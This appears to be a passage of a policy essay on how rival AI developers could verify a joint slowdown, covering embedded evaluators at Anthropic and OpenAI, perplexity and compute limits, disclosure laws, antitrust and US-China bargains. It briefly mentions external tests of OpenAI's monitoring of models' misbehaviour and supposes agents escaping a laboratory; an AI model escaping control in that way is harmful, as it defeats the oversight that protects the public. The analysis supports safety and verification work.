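The leading American developers know from public test scores that their released models are close in capability. They can suspect a close race even if internal models stay secret, so some of the harm may already have happened. Disclosure could still surprise them by showing that one company's hidden model is far ahead, or that none is.

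American and Chinese developers seem to be further apart. If dropping every precaution would gain a developer three months, a six-month lead would be a Δ of 2, which is enough for full precautions even at an enmity of 1. Two American companies a month apart would take full precautions only if their enmity were at most one third. With these invented numbers, it would be safer for an American leader to compare capabilities with a Chinese follower than with a domestic rival it disliked equally.

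But both models treat capabilities as fixed before the race begins, so neither accounts for how disclosure might help a follower, if only by showing that a result is possible. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reporting how capable an AI system is without explaining how its developer built it.

Close rivals can also make the race safer by reducing their enmity. When capabilities are public in Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, the capability gap divided by enmity, so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They note that secrecy can hinder that trust, even where it would otherwise lower the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose sharing technology with developers that are clearly behind, or paying them, in return for staying out of the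 race. This would do little when two developers each have a good chance of winning.

Developers that might be evenly matched would do better to agree on how to check each other's precautions, and how to respond to cheating, before they exchange test results. Otherwise they could learn that they are evenly matched when neither can yet see or respond to what the other does next.

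## What developers would have to disclose to slow down together

Two developers that agree to slow down each need evidence that the other has done so. Neither needs to know how the other builds its models, and each has good reason to keep its own methods secret. An agreement therefore depends on whether each company can show how fast it is progressing without revealing methods that would help its rival catch up.

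### What a partner needs to know

| Information | What it tells a partner | How much it helps a rival catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Who is ahead, and whether anyone has crossed an agreed limit | Little, if it comes as a score |
| Rate of progress | Whether the developer has slowed down | Little |
| Computing power in use | Whether a large training run has stopped | Little as a total, more if it shows how the developer divides it up |
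| Automation of research | Whether the developer can speed up without more chips | A lot, if it shows which tasks AI does and how |
| Plans | Whether the developer is preparing to restart | A lot, if they show methods and launch dates |

A developer's rate of progress is the most direct evidence of a slowdown. A single test score isn't enough, because a developer with a very strong model may have stopped last month or may be working at full speed on the next one. An evaluator has to run the same tests on the developer's best internal model at two or more different times.

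Scores would be slow to show that a developer had slowed down. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a developer at half speed would be only 1.75 points below the trend after three months. If each score is uncertain by three points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by 4.2 points, and the shortfall would take about seven months to exceed that. An evaluator inside the company could run more tests and get an answer sooner, but a partner in the slowdown would still want faster evidence, such as idle chips or a postponed training run.

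A partner also needs to know who is ahead, because that affects what counts as cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's account of how two firms could pace each other, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait. The leader therefore expects the follower to go at full speed. But if the two are almost level, comparing scores could tempt both to cut corners.

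A model's architecture, its training data and the reasons research is speeding up are details that would mostly help a rival. An outsider can report the speed of progress without revealing them. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic removed the explanation of what was driving the acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it could show others how to go faster.

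In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. A partner that monitored only Anthropic's chips would have missed that its speed had nearly doubled. The partner therefore needs at least a summary of how far AI has automated research, though this is difficult to measure. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

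Plans matter because a developer can prepare for a sprint while keeping its promise to slow down, as the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear tests before it resumed testing in 1961. But a partner could accept advance notice instead of full plans. A developer might promise 60 days' warning before any training run above a certain size, without revealing the run's purpose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

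Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They have since done so on very different terms. Both had let outsiders in for shorter projects earlier in the year.

| Arrangement | Who looks, and for how long | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, once, in February and March | Internal models and their written reasoning, plus private evidence about risks | Its own conclusions, but the companies must approve any private evidence |
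| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks in July and August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
| Anthropic, since October | Six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Their own assessments, with redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, since November | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | Two reports, but OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
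| OpenAI and Transluce, since November | Transluce, for about six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their alignment | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The spring pilot is the closest precedent for checking a joint slowdown, because one evaluator, METR, examined four competitors at about the same time. By METR's account, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had no editorial control over the public one. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it relies on developers for access to their models, which they could withdraw.

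Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders the most access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on redactions in categories defined beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

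Anthropic compares the six independent researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

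But six people don't need to read everything if they can choose what to read. By the same arithmetic as for the spy planes over the Soviet Union, evaluators who inspected a random fifth of a company's training runs would have an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one run from a secret sprint of ten. If the company chose which fifth they saw, it could reduce that chance to zero.

OpenAI has kept much more control over that choice. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR proposed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

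OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it decides which employees Apollo can interview, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI has agreed not to hide findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report any refusal to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal.

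*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* both conclude that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Zvi still welcomes them as a first step, but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A promise to slow down would be one of those commitments.

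Under these terms OpenAI could mislead a partner without lying. It could move its main effort to a run outside the agreed scope, or offer interviews only with people who know nothing about that run. Anthropic would find it harder to mislead a partner, because it would have to hide a project from people who use the same internal tools as its own staff. A small team could still work on separate systems or claim that the project concerned architecture.

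Neither company has arranged for evaluators to tell a rival anything. The evaluators mostly study whether models misbehave, so the companies would also have to ask them to measure how fast AI development is progressing and let them share the results.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has also proposed a measure that every developer could report. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

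*H* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better. On a test set taken from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model scoring 0.99 typically gives the correct token a 37 per cent probability, and one scoring 0.76 gives it 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50 per cent.

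He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody will cross until safety research reaches a specific milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any useful task. It also misses improvements made after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that score small improvements in perplexity would represent large gains in intelligence.

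The biggest loophole in a slowdown based on perplexity limits would be that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from post-training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have done little to slow OpenAI during those years. A developer that accepted one now could stop improving its base model and keep competing through post-training.

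The problem of comparing scores looks easier to fix. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could compare the two directly because it divides text into tokens the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte, which measures prediction per unit of text instead of per token. If one model divides 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, and another divides them into 200 tokens and scores 1.0, they predict the text equally well, because both total 200 nats, or 0.29 bits per byte.

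OpenAI and Microsoft each reported their own scores. A developer could raise its score by training on the test text, or it could leave its best model unreported. A testing body could prevent the first by keeping its text secret, but only somebody inside the company would notice that a model was missing.

Anthropic has not published equivalent figures, but this is only weak evidence that it is hiding something. Zvi explains that American securities law restricts what the company can say until 14 December because it has just sold shares, and that a new figure could lead investors to ask why the prospectus left it out.

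A shared limit on capability would also erase the leader's lead. Suppose the leader reaches the limit six months before a follower that works at the same speed, and the safety milestone takes another year. The follower will reach the limit halfway through that year, and both will resume from the same capability. A speed limit would preserve the gap in capability, so a leader that fears being overtaken should prefer it, although a capability limit would also stop the follower from passing the leader while both obeyed.

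### Counting chips

A cloud provider or an inspector could continuously monitor a developer's chip and electricity use while learning very little about its methods. Monitoring would work best if the developer paused all its computing, because idle chips use much less power. But a developer that pauses training will normally continue to serve customers. Reinforcement learning can look much like answering customers' questions, so the developer could report this training as customer use. It could also rent more chips through another company.

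Better methods can also cancel out a limit on chips. If a developer gave up half of its computing power but learned to use the rest twice as efficiently, it would progress as fast as before, even though an inspector would correctly report a 50 per cent cut. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure. Neither measure is enough alone, because perplexity would reveal more efficient pre-training but not a large expansion of post-training, which a count of chips might reveal.

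### What the law already requires

Three laws oblige developers to tell officials something about models that the public may not have seen.

| Law | What officials receive | When | How a developer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Assess the risk narrowly or summarise it vaguely |
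| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Decide that an event was not an incident |
| The European Union's AI Act | Notice that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Within two weeks | Argue that a model it does not sell is outside the law |

California's rule comes closest to what developers would need to slow down together, because it covers internal use and normally requires a summary every quarter. It also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the summaries cover how dangerous a model is, not how fast the developer is advancing, and California keeps them confidential. Every frontier model now exceeds the European threshold, so a notice shows that a strong model exists but not how strong it is.

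A rival therefore learns almost nothing about a developer's speed from any of these laws. They would help a slowdown mainly by giving officials a regular channel to the companies. A legislature could add the rate of progress to the quarterly summaries more easily than it could build a new inspection system.

### Secrecy, trade secrets and antitrust

Disclosure can also make the party that discloses vulnerable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is obeying an agreement often reveal what an enemy would need to attack it. States can reach a deal only if inspections can prove compliance well enough without exposing too much. Reconnaissance satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union because each could count the other's missile launchers without sending inspectors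 into its bases.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic that states could manage this trade-off for artificial superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, a coordination problem that verification could be enough to solve. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could look for it and leave ordinary business alone. They think inspections have worked in the past under these conditions.

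Their argument fits a single enormous government project better than it fits today's companies. Anthropic uses the same kinds of chips and models to serve customers and to build its next model, so an inspector can't check how fast it is developing that model without looking closely at its business. That makes pacing harder to verify than a ban on a separate project.

Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA. During the summer test, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers and kept their devices on its premises. Its newer protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A trade secret also keeps its legal protection when a company shows it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential. The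 fear is still reasonable because METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, though this also makes METR better able to compare them.

American antitrust law is a more serious obstacle to the slowdown itself. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly could look like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Developers could argue that they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

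Developers can lawfully ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they can lobby together for a law that requires all of them to slow down. Each can also slow down or publish its scores on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. If the companies want a binding agreement, an exemption from Congress would be much safer than a favourable letter from the department, which could later reverse its position.

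Even a developer that obeys all these rules can choose which facts to reveal. It might publish the score that makes it look slow and withhold the others. Developers can make this harder by agreeing beforehand on which measures to publish and when, and by letting evaluators say what they were not allowed to see.

### A referee that answers only yes or no

An evaluator could avoid much of this by telling the companies only whether each had crossed an agreed limit. Rivals would learn nothing about each other's methods and little about the size of the lead. Exchanging yes-or-no answers also creates less antitrust risk than exchanging detailed plans, but it would not make an agreement to slow down legal.

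Selective disclosure would remain a problem. The referee would have to see every important model and training run before it could say that nobody had crossed the limit, and its answer could be misleading if a company left any out. The referee would also hold several companies' secrets, which would make it a valuable target for hackers.

A short answer is also hard to check. Suppose the referee inspects a company every month, detects 90 per cent of violations, and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months without a violation. If the company cheats in one month out of ten, a third of all alarms will be false. An honest company would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A partner that returned to full speed at the first alarm would probably end a good agreement by mistake before long.

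The companies could require a second, deeper inspection before anyone responded to an alarm. That would reduce false alarms but delay detection, giving a real cheat a few more weeks. They could allow for this by setting the limit below the level they feared. A referee who reports only yes or no is probably the best way to share results between rivals, provided the referee has at least the access METR has at Anthropic.

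### Disclosure between states

The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on an inspector. METR is an American organisation that works closely with American companies, so Beijing has little reason to trust it, and Washington would be equally wary of a Chinese institute. Each government would also worry that inspectors might find military secrets.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have started with something smaller, and the clearest result so far is a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

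The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if a swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory in the other country. But it deals with incidents, so neither side will learn from it whether the other has slowed down. The governments could build on it by notifying each other of very large training runs, which would reveal little about methods and would test whether each side keeps its word.

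### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also give a follower a reason to stay behind. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which trades civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build the bomb. They write that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though American and Soviet security guarantees also helped keep the number low.

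They analyse the bargain in a model in which two states choose at every stage whether to do research and what to share. Some discoveries turn out to harm both states, and the first to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage. If the leader only paid the follower to stay out, the payments would end once the follower was too far behind to threaten it. The follower would foresee this and refuse. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

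When both first place and ordinary advances in AI are very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose first place is worth 100 to either state, the leader loses 10 by sharing technology, and the follower gains 30 from receiving it. The leader benefits from the deal only if the follower would otherwise have more than a 10 per cent chance of winning, so a distant follower has too little to offer. The follower benefits only if its chance is below 30 per cent, because a closer follower would be giving up too much. If the race might also cause a disaster, both states would gain more by avoiding the race, so the deal would work over a wider range of chances.

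Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even if the leader can't be sure that the follower has stopped, or the follower can't be sure that the leader is sharing everything it promised. A leader that hid its discoveries would often have to give up the profit from selling them, which gives it a reason not to hide them. That incentive is weaker in AI, where a developer can use a hidden model to build the next one.

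They suggest that the leader might share all its research up to a certain date. For the United States and China, that date would have to be recent. Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind and already learn a good deal from American models without permission, so year-old research would help them little. Research from last month would help them much more, but it could bring them close enough to race. Chips might be a better offer, because China can't easily copy them and the United States could stop deliveries if China broke its promise. But chips that had already arrived would still speed up Chinese research, and Amodei wants the United States to withhold them for that reason.
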